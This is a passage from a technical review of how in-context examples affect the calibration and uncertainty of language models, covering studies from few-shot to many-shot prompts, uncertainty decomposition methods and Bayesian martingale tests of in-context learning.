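The first example also changes which words the model treats as likely. Zhang and colleagues recorded the average probability of the model's chosen label before any renormalisation. On CB, which has three labels, it was 0.193 without examples. Even if the other two labels had been just as likely, the three would have totalled only 0.58, so at least 42% of the probability went to words that were not labels. The chosen label's average probability rose to 0.566 with one example, and was 0.629 with four and 0.577 with eight.

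That makes the zero-shot figures hard to interpret. A model with an average confidence of 0.193 and an accuracy of 0.500 would have an ECE of at least 0.307, yet the table lists 0.069 for CB. The ECE must therefore come from different probabilities, presumably the renormalised ones. It describes how the model divided its probability among the three labels, even though the model would often have written something else if it hadn't been restricted to them.

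Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors are high with few examples partly because one example cannot reduce "aleatoric" uncertainty, though they seem to mean epistemic uncertainty. The idea is reasonable because one labelled review shows the format but gives little information about where the line between the labels lies. But the idea doesn't explain why the model's confidence fails to reflect that uncertainty.

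Some of these figures are also less reliable than they appear. CB's validation set has only 56 questions, so the noise floor is about 0.13 for a model that is right 80% of the time. For SST-2, the main results give an ECE of 0.163 with one example and 0.080 with eight, but an appendix table with standard deviations gives 0.339 and 0.287. If the appendix figures are right, the one row that fits the headline finding no longer does. The other four base models have similar curves, which supports the main results, and either set of figures implies underconfidence.

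### Better calibration without better separation

Kadavath and colleagues also had their models judge their own answers. A model first answered questions on trivia, arithmetic, passages with a missing word, school mathematics and programming. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. One version of the prompt contained six hand-written examples about trivia, arithmetic and missing words. The paper still calls this version zero-shot. Another version contained twenty examples from the same set of questions as the answer being judged.

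Calibration was poor with the hand-written prompt. On arithmetic, for instance, the largest model gave almost all of its answers more than 50% confidence, including the incorrect ones. Twenty examples from the right set improved calibration a great deal, but they had much less effect on AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

A shift of all the confidences in one direction would have this effect. Three of the six hand-written examples are true, but if a model answers only 20% of some set of questions correctly, twenty examples from that set would include about four true ones, which is a good reason to lower every probability. This would bring average confidence closer to accuracy without changing the order of the answers, and therefore without changing AUROC. The paper's results fit this explanation but don't establish it.

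The twenty-example prompt also had the best Brier score on every set of questions. But on mathematics and programming, the hand-written prompt seemed to pick out right answers better when the researchers kept only answers with a probability of "true" above 50%. They suggest this may be because the answers in these two sets are long.

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of examples given to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI, on 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and 100 factual questions from Web Questions. More examples lowered ECE but not MacroCE, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

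Their explanation is that examples make the model more reliable on questions it can answer, which improves the overall match between confidence and accuracy. On questions that are too hard for it, examples can't supply the missing knowledge but may still raise its confidence. When they do, the calibration error on those questions grows, and the easier questions can't outweigh it in MacroCE.

One of the two measures can improve while the other stays the same. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.85 on right answers and 0.75 on wrong ones. Its overall confidence is 0.81, which is 21 points too high. With more examples in the prompt, accuracy rises to 70% and both confidences go up by two points. Overall confidence is now 0.84, only 14 points too high. MacroCE is 0.45 in both cases because the difference between the average confidence on right and wrong answers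 is still 0.10.

The test was too small for a change of a few points to mean much by itself. At 60% accuracy, the noise floor with ten bins is about 0.08 for 229 questions and 0.12 for 100. But the result agrees with the self-evaluation experiment, which used different models and questions and measured AUROC. In both, adding examples brought confidence closer to accuracy on average but helped much less in identifying which answers to check.

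### Newer models

Dhar and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models in 2026 on eight tasks, including spotting toxic comments, answering medical questions and sorting requests to a voice assistant into sixty categories. Every prompt listed the allowed labels. They published curves of calibration error against *k* for Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model from 2025.

The average calibration error fell only slightly with more examples, and the trend was less consistent on individual tasks. On wikitoxic, a set of Wikipedia comments, the error fluctuated erratically at the largest values of *k*. On when2call, in which the model decides whether a request needs an external tool, the error rose while accuracy stayed about the same. Phi-4-mini was poorly calibrated on when2call overall, with an average ECE of 36.4% and an accuracy of 52.6%.

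The swings on wikitoxic may be partly noise, since the standard deviation of the error on that task was 2.7 points with randomly chosen examples. A steady rise, such as the one on when2call, is harder to explain by chance.

Averaged over Phi-4-mini, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the improvement was mild. Mean ECE fell from 19.0% with three to ten examples to 18.1% with five to fifteen, and the multi-class Brier score fell from 0.451 to 0.432. The two ranges of example counts overlap, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. If ECE fell linearly, these figures would imply a drop of about a quarter of a percentage point for each added example, or three points between three examples and fifteen.

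The differences between models were much larger. With random examples in the prompt, average ECE was 25.7% for Phi-4-mini, 20.9% for Gemma 4 and 10.2% for Qwen3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model in the study, had an ECE of 12.2% on four of the tasks with five to eight examples. The study did not include any of the leading models of late 2026.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments agree better when the first example is considered separately. LLaMA-30B's average error over seven tasks rose by almost seven points between zero examples and one. Between three and eight examples it fell from 0.156 to 0.143, which is also about a quarter of a point per example. The averages from Dhar and colleagues start at three examples, so they leave out the step where LLaMA-30B changed most. From three examples on, average calibration improves slowly in both studies, even though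 the models are three years apart and one study used bins while the other used smooth ECE.

The effect of the first example depends on how well the model did without it. On SST-2, which has two labels, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model was right 48.3% of the time with no examples, slightly worse than chance. Its ECE was only 0.051 because its confidence was also close to 50%. One example raised its accuracy to 91.8% and its ECE to 0.134. If the model had been equally confident in every answer in each setting, its Brier score would have improved from 0.252 to 0.093 despite the higher ECE.

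Even CommonsenseQA, where calibration got worse and never recovered, looks better by this standard. Suppose LLaMA-30B had the same confidence in every answer and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other four options. Its multi-class Brier score would have fallen from 0.77 without examples to 0.65 with eight. With the same accuracy and perfect calibration, it would have reached 0.54. The examples improved the model's probabilities overall, but overconfidence removed almost half of the possible gain.

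Zhang and colleagues explain the conflict with the earlier Anthropic results by noting that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters may do poorly without examples. Size can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-30B, which they tested, had a higher error with one example than with none on six of the eight tasks. Kadavath and colleagues didn't test values between zero and five, but that doesn't fully explain the conflict either, because LLaMA-30B's error with four examples was still above its zero-shot level on six tasks.

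The form of the question probably matters too. A zero-shot prompt with lettered options already shows the model which answers are possible. The SST-2 prompt for LLaMA contains only the review and the word "Sentiment:", so the first example also has to supply the labels. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration when the model had to write out the whole answer instead of a letter. But LLaMA's calibration got much worse on CommonsenseQA, even though those prompts also listed lettered options. Listing the options is evidently not enough to prevent this, at least when the model writes an explanation first.

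Further training also changes a model's accuracy and calibration without examples. Zhang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on the four classification tasks. Without examples, the base model had an average accuracy of 53% and an average ECE of 0.072. The chat model was more accurate, at 69%, but its ECE was 0.164. Eight examples raised the base model's average ECE to 0.100 and lowered the chat model's to 0.127. With examples, another chat model, Vicuna, became better calibrated on RTE and SST-2 but worse calibrated on CB and AG News.

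This fits the mild improvement in the 2026 experiments, which used only instruction-tuned models. Such models often start with a high error. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, and that the chat format added another 2.7. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight such pairs without examples and found that the instruction-tuned version had the higher error in five pairs but the lower error in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, instruction tuning cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.066, which leaves much less error for examples to correct.

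## Experiments with tens to hundreds of examples

Researchers have tested prompts with hundreds and even thousands of examples, but they have mostly measured accuracy. No one seems to have published a measurement of ECE with more than a hundred examples in the prompt. Dhar and colleagues, who have the newest curves of calibration error, used no more than about twenty. The closest evidence for longer prompts is indirect. *Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) measured predictive entropy with up to 256 examples, but entropy doesn't measure calibration.

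### Measuring entropy with six sets of examples

Wang and colleagues mainly tested the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-7B. The prompts contained up to 128 examples for three easy tasks (AG News, SST-2 and CommonsenseQA) and up to 240 for three hard ones. The hard tasks are logic puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects, with clues such as which bird on a branch is to the left of another. For all six tasks, the expected answer is a single number or letter.

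The procedure for each test question has five steps:

1. Draw *k* examples at random from the task's training set and put them in the prompt.
2. Generate ten outputs with beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once.
3. Combine the probabilities of the outputs by label, and rescale them so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat these steps with five more random sets of *k* examples, to get six probability distributions in all.
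5. Average the six distributions and compute the entropy of the average, called the total uncertainty.

Suppose a task has two labels and two example sets. With one set, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, and with the other 0.3. The average probability is 0.6, so the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the averaged distribution, is 0.97 bits. The separate distributions have entropies of 0.47 and 0.88 bits, or 0.68 on average. The total is higher because it includes disagreement between the example sets, which someone using a single prompt can't see.

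The researchers also set the temperature to 0.7, dividing the logits by 0.7 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities more extreme. With two labels, for instance, a confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.88. The paper does not specify whether the recorded probabilities include this step. If they do, the models' confidence before this step was lower than the entropies suggest at every value of *k*.

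### Where uncertainty fell and where it rose

Wang and colleagues measured how each question's total uncertainty changed from its value with four examples, counting only changes above a threshold. For Llama on AG News, uncertainty fell for 83.6% of the questions with 16 examples. With 128 examples, it fell for 90.8% and rose for 8.65%.

On the seven-object puzzles, it took many more examples for Llama's uncertainty to fall on most questions. With 20 examples in the prompt, uncertainty fell for 48.4% of the questions and rose for 48.8%. Those figures were 59.2% and 38.0% with 80 examples, and 83.3% and 15.3% with 240.

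The table shows results for all three models at the largest number of examples, 128 for the first three tasks and 240 for the puzzles. Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which uncertainty was lower than with four examples, the percentage on which it was higher, and the net change in accuracy from those two groups, in percentage points.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Qwen1.5-7B |
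|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.8 / 8.65 / +15.4 | 78.8 / 16.45 / +9.7 | 83.8 / 12.6 / +8.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.1 / 5.6 / +7.6 | 90.0 / 8.6 / +14.3 | 71.8 / 2.4 / −0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.2 / 16.6 / +4.4 | 36.0 / 23.6 / +1.2 | 15.0 / 72.6 / −2.0 |
| Three objects | 62.3 / 34.5 / +10.0 | 81.6 / 9.6 / +18.8 | 36.0 / 60.8 / −4.4 |
| Five objects | 83.8 / 13.1 / +9.3 | 79.2 / 15.4 / +1.0 | 69.2 / 15.4 / +0.8 |
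| Seven objects | 83.3 / 15.3 / +11.6 | 96.5 / 1.17 / 0.0 | 52.5 / 45.3 / +1.1 |

With more examples, Llama became more certain and more accurate on every task. Qwen1.5 was the exception to the general pattern. On CommonsenseQA and the three-object puzzles, it became less certain about most questions and less accurate. The drop in accuracy was larger at some intermediate numbers of examples. With 32 examples on CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 14 points lower than with four.

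In four cases (Mistral on the five- and seven-object puzzles, and Qwen on SST-2 and the five-object puzzles), uncertainty fell for most questions while accuracy changed by a point or less. Confidence therefore rose without a matching gain in accuracy, which improves calibration if the model was underconfident with four examples and worsens it if the model was already overconfident. The paper doesn't report average confidence, so readers can't tell which happened.

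Some of the figures also look unreliable. Mistral's accuracy change on the seven-object puzzles is exactly zero at all five values of *k*, although the text describes consistent improvements for this model. Two appendix entries are impossible because the percentages of questions with lower and higher uncertainty add up to more than 100. These percentages are 79.3% and 44.4% for Mistral on the three-object puzzles with 80 examples, and 54.4% and 100% for Qwen on the seven-object puzzles with 40 examples.

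The number of test questions seems to vary too. With up to 80 examples, nearly all of Llama's percentages on the puzzles are multiples of 0.4, as they would be with 250 questions, but none are with 240 examples. The change between 20 and 240 examples may therefore be partly due to different questions.

### Entropy as a guide to wrong answers

Wang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well high entropy predicted wrong answers. Some values rose considerably between four and 128 examples, although the paper describes them as high and stable. Llama's rose from 0.725 to 0.837 on AG News and from 0.636 to 0.798 on CommonsenseQA, and Mistral's rose from 0.685 to 0.871 on SST-2. Most of the other values on the easy tasks changed little, and Qwen's on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.801 to 0.770.

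This result is more encouraging than those from the experiments with up to twenty examples, in which examples improved calibration more than they improved the separation of right and wrong answers. The rise from 0.64 to 0.80 is a large gain for a user who wants to know which answers to check, even if the confidences are too high.

The values for the puzzles are harder to believe. Llama's AUROC on the seven-object puzzles with four examples is 0.997, which would mean that its entropy separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly on a task the researchers chose for its difficulty. The values for the three-object puzzles also seem to include a copying error, since Llama and Mistral both have 0.966 with 120 examples and 0.947 with 240, and Qwen has the same 0.966.

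### What entropy and accuracy imply about calibration

*Uncertainty Unveiled* reports no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram, even in its appendix. But the appendix does give average entropy and accuracy for two larger instruction-tuned models, and from these we can calculate a limit on how well calibrated the models can be.

A low average entropy is possible only if average confidence is high. If the average entropy is $\bar H$ bits, $K$ is the number of labels and conf is the average confidence, then

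$$\mathrm{conf} \ge 1 - \frac{\bar H}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar H \le h(\mathrm{conf}) + (1-\mathrm{conf})\log_2(K-1)$$

where $h(c)$ is the entropy of a two-way split into $c$ and $1-c$. The left-hand formula gives the lowest possible average confidence. It holds because a prediction with confidence $c$ always has an entropy of at least $2(1-c)$ bits. The right-hand formula gives the highest possible one. For a given average confidence, entropy is greatest when the model is equally confident in every answer and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other labels.

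The table applies these limits to Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, on the assumption that the entropies use natural logarithms.

| Model and task | *k* | Entropy | Possible average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, AG News | 2 | 0.148 | 89.3–97.4% | 87.6% |
| 14B, AG News | 256 | 0.065 | 95.3–99.0% | 90.5% |
| 14B, five objects | 1 | 0.345 | 75.1–93.1% | 62.4% |
| 14B, five objects | 240 | 0.245 | 82.3–95.5% | 72.8% |
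| 32B, AG News | 2 | 0.220 | 84.1–95.8% | 88.9% |
| 32B, AG News | 128 | 0.049 | 96.5–99.3% | 92.8% |
| 32B, five objects | 1 | 0.353 | 74.5–92.9% | 74.8% |
| 32B, five objects | 120 | 0.202 | 85.4–96.5% | 84.1% |

The 14B model was overconfident even with the longest prompts, by at least 4.8 points on AG News and 9.5 points on the puzzles. The 32B model was overconfident by at least 3.7 points on AG News with 128 examples. Its minimum on the puzzles was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the ECE of the pooled predictions is at least as large as these values.

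The ranges are too wide to show whether the additional examples helped. On AG News, the 14B model's overconfidence could have fallen from 9.8 points to 4.8, or risen from 1.7 to 8.5.

The assumption about logarithms is cautious, because if the entropies are in bits, the models were even more confident. The gap between confidence and accuracy is also larger if the accuracies are averages over single prompts rather than the accuracy of the pooled prediction, since a single prompt has lower entropy on average. But if the recorded probabilities reflect the temperature setting, some of the overconfidence comes from that setting rather than the model.

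Wang and colleagues recommend a relatively large *k* because they say it improves both performance and reliability. Their results support the advice on performance for Llama and the larger models, but not for Qwen1.5, whose accuracy on the three-object puzzles was 22 points lower with 80 examples than with four. The advice on reliability depends on treating lower entropy as good in itself. With 256 examples on AG News, the 14B model's average confidence is above 95%, which implies an error rate below 5%, but it gets almost one answer in ten wrong.

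### Two components with disputed names

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the fall in total uncertainty to a fall in epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove. They take their method of separating the two kinds from Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, who developed it for prompts with few examples. If $p_1, \dots, p_L$ are the distributions from $L$ example sets, the method splits total uncertainty like this:

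$$H\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} p_l\Big) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} H(p_l)}_{\text{within example sets}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{between example sets}}$$

In the earlier example with two sets, the total of 0.97 bits splits into 0.68 within sets and 0.30 between them (the parts are rounded). Ling and colleagues call the part within sets epistemic and the part between sets aleatoric. They reason that the examples are data, so uncertainty from the choice of examples is data uncertainty, while the uncertainty that remains when the examples are fixed comes from the model and its settings.

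Two extreme cases show the problem with these names. Suppose the task is to predict a fair coin, and the model correctly gives heads and tails 50% each with every example set. All the uncertainty is then within sets and counts as epistemic, although no amount of data could remove it. Now suppose there are so few examples that the model gives "positive" a probability of 100% with one set and "negative" 100% with another. All the uncertainty is then between sets and counts as aleatoric, although more examples would probably remove it.

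The usual convention is closer to the reverse. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, describe the definitions used by Ling and colleagues as non-standard. In their own definition, a hidden quantity $\theta$ stands for the task that the model infers from the examples $D$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy that would remain if $\theta$ were known, and epistemic uncertainty is the rest:

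$$H(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\, H(y \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Swapping the two names would not fully fix the older method, because its within-set part is the entire entropy of a prediction from one prompt. That entropy includes both label noise and any uncertainty that remains about what the task is.

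The finding about epistemic uncertainty is therefore less informative than it seems. A fall in the within-set part means that the model became more confident when it saw a single, longer prompt. This is almost the same observation as the fall in total uncertainty, so it doesn't explain that fall. The added confidence could come from knowledge the model gained from the examples, or it could be unjustified.

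The finding also fails in some tests of the larger models, even with the original names. For Qwen2.5-14B on AG News, total uncertainty fell by 0.083 between two and 256 examples, and the between-set part accounted for 0.052 of this. For Qwen2.5-32B on the five-object puzzles, total uncertainty fell by 0.151, and the between-set part accounted for 0.112. In the other two combinations of model and task, most of the fall was within sets.

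By the usual convention, a fall in the between-set part of the uncertainty is the better evidence that examples remove epistemic uncertainty, because it means the model's answer depends less on which examples it was given. But some of this fall would occur with any reasonable learner, because large random samples resemble each other more than small ones do.

### Newer ways to separate the two kinds

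Jayasekera and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty by adding an extra question to the prompt, usually a slight variation on the test question, with possible answers supplied by the model. They measure the entropy of the model's prediction for the test question after adding each answer. For example, if the entropy falls from 0.8 bits to an average of 0.6 bits, at least 0.2 bits must have been epistemic, because information about the task removed them. The remaining 0.6 bits are an upper limit on the aleatoric part.

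This reasoning holds only if the order of the examples doesn't affect the model's predictions, but in language models it does. The researchers therefore average predictions over shuffled prompts and discard any extra question whose mere presence changes the prediction. They acknowledge that these steps make the model only approximately consistent with the theory.

On an artificial classification task with Qwen2.5-14B, epistemic uncertainty fell as examples were added, and it fell fastest for inputs in the region the examples covered. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed fairly stable and was highest where the two classes overlapped. Both results match the usual definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty.

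Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, also call the two parts of uncertainty aleatoric and epistemic, but calculate them using the model's internal activity. They first find the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that matter most for a task. They then add up the activity of these heads for each prompt and feed the sum back into the model about a third of the way through its layers. The sum is supposed to represent the task the model has inferred from the prompt, so they use the entropy of the resulting prediction as the aleatoric part and its difference from the original entropy as the epistemic part. They intervene only once per prompt, and the calculation allows the difference to be negative.

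To test the methods, they made the examples gradually more ambiguous and checked whether the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty rose. In one test, they varied how many of the examples were questions with two correct answers. For three sizes of LLaMA2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the rank correlations were 0.64, 0.44 and 0.29 with the new method, and −0.09, −0.10 and −0.38 with the method of Ling and colleagues.

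The older method did better when the researchers flipped the labels of some examples. With the largest LLaMA2 on AG News, its correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the new method. This contrast makes sense if the older method's score is its between-set part. Random label errors differ from one example set to the next, so the model's predictions also differ between sets. A question with two right answers splits the model's probability the same way with every set, so it mainly raises the entropy within sets.

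Total entropy alone did almost as well as the new method in many of these tests, with correlations of 0.51, 0.43 and 0.21 on the questions with two answers. All of these methods divide the entropy of the model's own predictions into parts. If the model is overconfident, that entropy is too low, and dividing it won't reveal this.

### A proposed mechanism

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause of the lower entropy. They converted the intermediate state at each layer into scores (logits) for the answer letters, and averaged these over questions with the same correct answer. They conclude that more examples raise the highest logit and widen the gap between it and the others, so the softmax gives the correct letter a probability closer to 1.

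Only the top logit's lead over the other logits can make the model more confident, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's top logit rose from 24.98 with four examples to 28.01 with 128, but its average lead shrank from 2.86 to 2.53. If there were only two options, the smaller lead would lower the confidence from 0.946 to 0.926. Yet Llama's uncertainty fell for 81.2% of these questions.

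Qwen1.5 showed the opposite mismatch on CommonsenseQA, where its lead grew from 3.51 to 3.76 but its uncertainty rose for 72.6% of the questions. The proposed mechanism fits the results on the three-object puzzles better, because the leads of Llama and Mistral both grew between four and 240 examples and their uncertainty mostly fell.

The mismatches don't rule out the mechanism, because averages can hide what happens on individual questions. CommonsenseQA has five options, so confidence can rise while the lead over the runner-up shrinks, if the other three options fall far enough behind. Entropy also changes far from linearly with the lead, so two questions with leads of 5 and 0 have a different average entropy from two questions with leads of 2.5, even though the average lead is the same. Testing the mechanism properly would require all five logits for each question at each value of *k*.

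The paper also tracks the probabilities of the five answer options for one question across Mistral's layers. With four examples, the probabilities rise and fall erratically, and the model answers incorrectly. With 32 or more examples, the correct option becomes the most probable at about the 22nd of 32 layers and stays that way. Chung and colleagues have broader evidence that the model's internal representations stabilize as examples are added. They computed a task representation from the attention heads for prompts of different lengths, and found that each additional example changed it less and less. That could explain why entropy on easy tasks changes so little after the first few dozen examples.

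### Accuracy with up to thousands of examples

Studies of accuracy have used many more examples than studies of calibration. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested five classification tasks with between 6 and 151 labels. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by 36.8 points on average, and by 50.8 points on one task. To stay calibrated, the model's average confidence would have had to rise by the same amount.

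When accuracy stops rising, confidence should stop rising too. The number of examples at which accuracy levels off varies widely between models and tasks. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, used up to 5,390 examples from Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests in 77 categories. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per category, or about 3,850 to 5,390 in all. Llama-3.3-70B was more accurate with shorter prompts but lost accuracy with the longest. On difficult science questions, the 70B model was most accurate with four examples, which included worked reasoning.

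Earlier work had found such peaks. According to *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (2024), on more than half of their benchmarks Agarwal and colleagues got the best results from Gemini 1.5 Pro with fewer than the maximum number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues, by contrast, found that filling the context window did hardly any harm. They noted that when long prompts fail on a task, short ones often do badly too.

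In some cases a model doesn't use the information in additional examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compared language models with conventional algorithms, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, on tables of data. On a dataset about detecting contaminants, a random forest's accuracy rose from 71.0% with 32 examples to 84.6% with 512, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 55.0% to 53.1% and o3-mini's from 53.8% to 48.5%. On a banking dataset, however, GPT-5-mini improved from 85.4% to 87.8%. The comparison covers only accuracy, but if a model's confidence rose with the length of the prompt on the contaminant data, the whole increase would be overconfidence.

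Some of the improvement in accuracy comes from learning which labels exist. Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, on a task with 151 labels, without restricting their output to those labels. Accuracy levelled off early, but the number of invalid labels kept falling with more examples. Confidences renormalised over the allowed labels would not show this decline, because they exclude invalid labels.

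### Which examples, and in what order

The choice of examples matters less in long prompts. On Banking77, Bertsch and colleagues compared random examples with ones that shared words with the test question. The similar examples were better by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt, but by only 4.9 with 1,500. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this to save computation by combining a large fixed block of random examples with a few similar ones for each question. Upasani and colleagues found that similar examples worked best in small numbers, while random ones held up better as the prompt grew.

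A company with a long prompt is therefore likely to use nearly the same examples for every question, so that prompt's calibration error matters more to the company than the average error across many prompts.

Order also matters less with more examples, though it still has an effect. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. Upasani and colleagues still saw accuracy vary by 2 to 3% across ten random orders of the same Banking77 examples. Neither result shows how order affects confidence. A shuffle that lowers an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.70 may leave the prediction unchanged, but it could move the answer below the threshold at which a business accepts it without a check.

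Some orders of examples are much worse than others. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped the examples by label, accuracy on the task with 151 labels fell by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples, but grouping had very little effect in short prompts. In tests on LongICLBench, a 2024 benchmark of long prompts for tasks with many labels, models tended to favour labels that appeared late in the prompt.

A preference for late labels could leave the ECE low, because overconfidence in late labels can cancel underconfidence in early ones. Computing the ECE separately for early and late labels would reveal the preference.

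The mere presence of other text in a prompt may also affect confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked models to state their confidence in partly finished reasoning and found that, on average, they stated higher confidence in the same reasoning when the prompt contained additional context. That context did not consist of solved examples, and the confidence a model states can differ from its token probabilities. But if the effect carries over to solved examples and token probabilities, some of the confidence a model gains from a long prompt does not come from what the examples teach it.

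## Tests on problems where the correct uncertainty is known

Researchers have tested in-context learning on coins, random numbers and simple regression problems, where they can compare a model's forecast with the correct one at every *k*. A short calculation gives the correct forecast for a biased coin, whereas nobody can work out how confident a model should be after three examples from a set of film reviews.

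### What an ideal learner would do

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each task it might face, and updates it by the rules of probability as examples arrive. Suppose the prior is right, meaning that tasks come up as often as it implies. Let $D_k$ be the examples, $x$ the new input and $q$ the learner's forecast that the answer $y$ is 1. Then the learner is calibrated:

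$$\begin{aligned} q &= P(y=1 \mid D_k, x) \\ P(y=1 \mid q=c) &= \mathbb{E}\big[P(y=1 \mid D_k, x) \,\big|\, q=c\big] \\ &= \mathbb{E}[q \mid q=c] = c \end{aligned}$$

The forecast depends only on the examples and the input, so averaging over every prompt that leads to the forecast $c$ gives $c$. This holds for any number of examples *k*, including zero, so the learner is calibrated at every *k*. The same argument works for a vector of probabilities, which gives full calibration.

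The ideal learner is calibrated on average over tasks, but on a single task it can look badly miscalibrated. For example, suppose it predicts flips of a coin with an unknown rate of heads, starting from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $k$ flips, its forecast of heads is $(h+1)/(k+2)$. If the true rate is 0.9, the expected forecast is $(0.9k+1)/(k+2)$, which starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.9 from below, so the learner is underconfident on average. If the coin is fair, the learner tends to be overconfident, because a few chance heads or tails make one side look more likely than it is.

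| Flips seen | Coin with 90% heads: expected forecast of heads | Shortfall | Fair coin: average confidence in the likelier side | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.267 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.067 | 0.603 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.892 | 0.008 | 0.539 | 0.039 |

Over all the coins in the prior, the shortfalls and excesses cancel. An experimenter who tested only the fair coin would see the calibration error jump with the first example and then slowly fall, much as LLaMA's error did on several tasks, even though this learner is making no mistake. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to pool the predictions from many tasks, in a mix that matches the prior, before computing ECE. Averaging the separate errors of several tasks would not work, because ECE ignores the direction of the error.

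So a rise in ECE at small *k* doesn't prove that a model misuses its examples, though some rises may still occur because the model has the wrong prior, updates wrongly, or both.

### Learning without growing confident

Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the flips match this rate exactly. After 10 flips, the ideal learner's uncertainty about the rate has a standard deviation of 0.13. After 100 flips, the standard deviation is 0.045, about a third of that.

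Its forecasts hardly change, with the probability of heads rising from 0.667 to 0.696 and predictive entropy falling from 0.64 to 0.61 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Even if the learner knew the rate exactly, its predictive entropy would be 0.61 nats, because the next flip is still random. The learner has removed nearly all its epistemic uncertainty, so almost all the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

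A model whose confidence rose to 95% on this coin would be badly overconfident. Likewise, on a language task where labellers often disagree, the entropy of a good learner's predictions should level off well above zero.

### Do forecasts drift when a model invents data?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that every Bayesian learner must have, whatever its prior, when the order of the data carries no information. They call it the martingale property. If $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are the observations in the prompt, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one:

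$$p(Z_{k+1}=z \mid z_{1:k}) = p(Z_{k+m}=z \mid z_{1:k}) \quad \text{for every } m$$

To get the forecast on the right, the model generates the observations in between, adds them to the prompt, and then predicts. The average forecast over many such runs must stay the same, because the generated observations add no new information about the world. For example, after 7 heads in 10 flips, the ideal coin learner's forecast for heads is 8/12, or 0.667. If it generates one more flip, that flip is heads two thirds of the time, which raises the forecast to 9/13, and tails one third of the time, which lowers it to 8/13. The average is still 0.667.

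Falck and colleagues use a drug trial with 100 patients as their motivating example. Halfway through, the company asks a language model to fill in the remaining 50 outcomes many times, to see whether the trial is likely to succeed. If the forecast drifts as the model fills in outcomes, the prediction for patient 100 depends on how many invented outcomes come before it. They call this an "introspective hallucination".

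They derived two statistics from this property. Both use $J$ invented sequences of $m$ observations each:

$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\Big(g\big(z^{(j)}_{k+i}\big) - g\big(z^{(j)}_{k+i+m/2}\big)\Big)$$

$$T_{2,\ell} = \frac{1}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m-\ell-1}\big(z^{(j)}_{k+i+1} - z^{(j)}_{k+i+\ell}\big)\,z^{(j)}_{k+i}$$

For coins, $g$ leaves the value unchanged, so $T_1$ is the share of heads in the first half of the invented flips minus the share in the second half. $T_{2,\ell}$ compares how closely an invented flip is related to the next flip and to the flip $\ell$ places later. When a Bayesian learner invents a head, its probability of heads rises slightly, by the same amount for every later flip. Both statistics should therefore be near zero for such a learner. Falck and colleagues compared them with 95% ranges from a Bayesian reference model that invented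 data in the same way.

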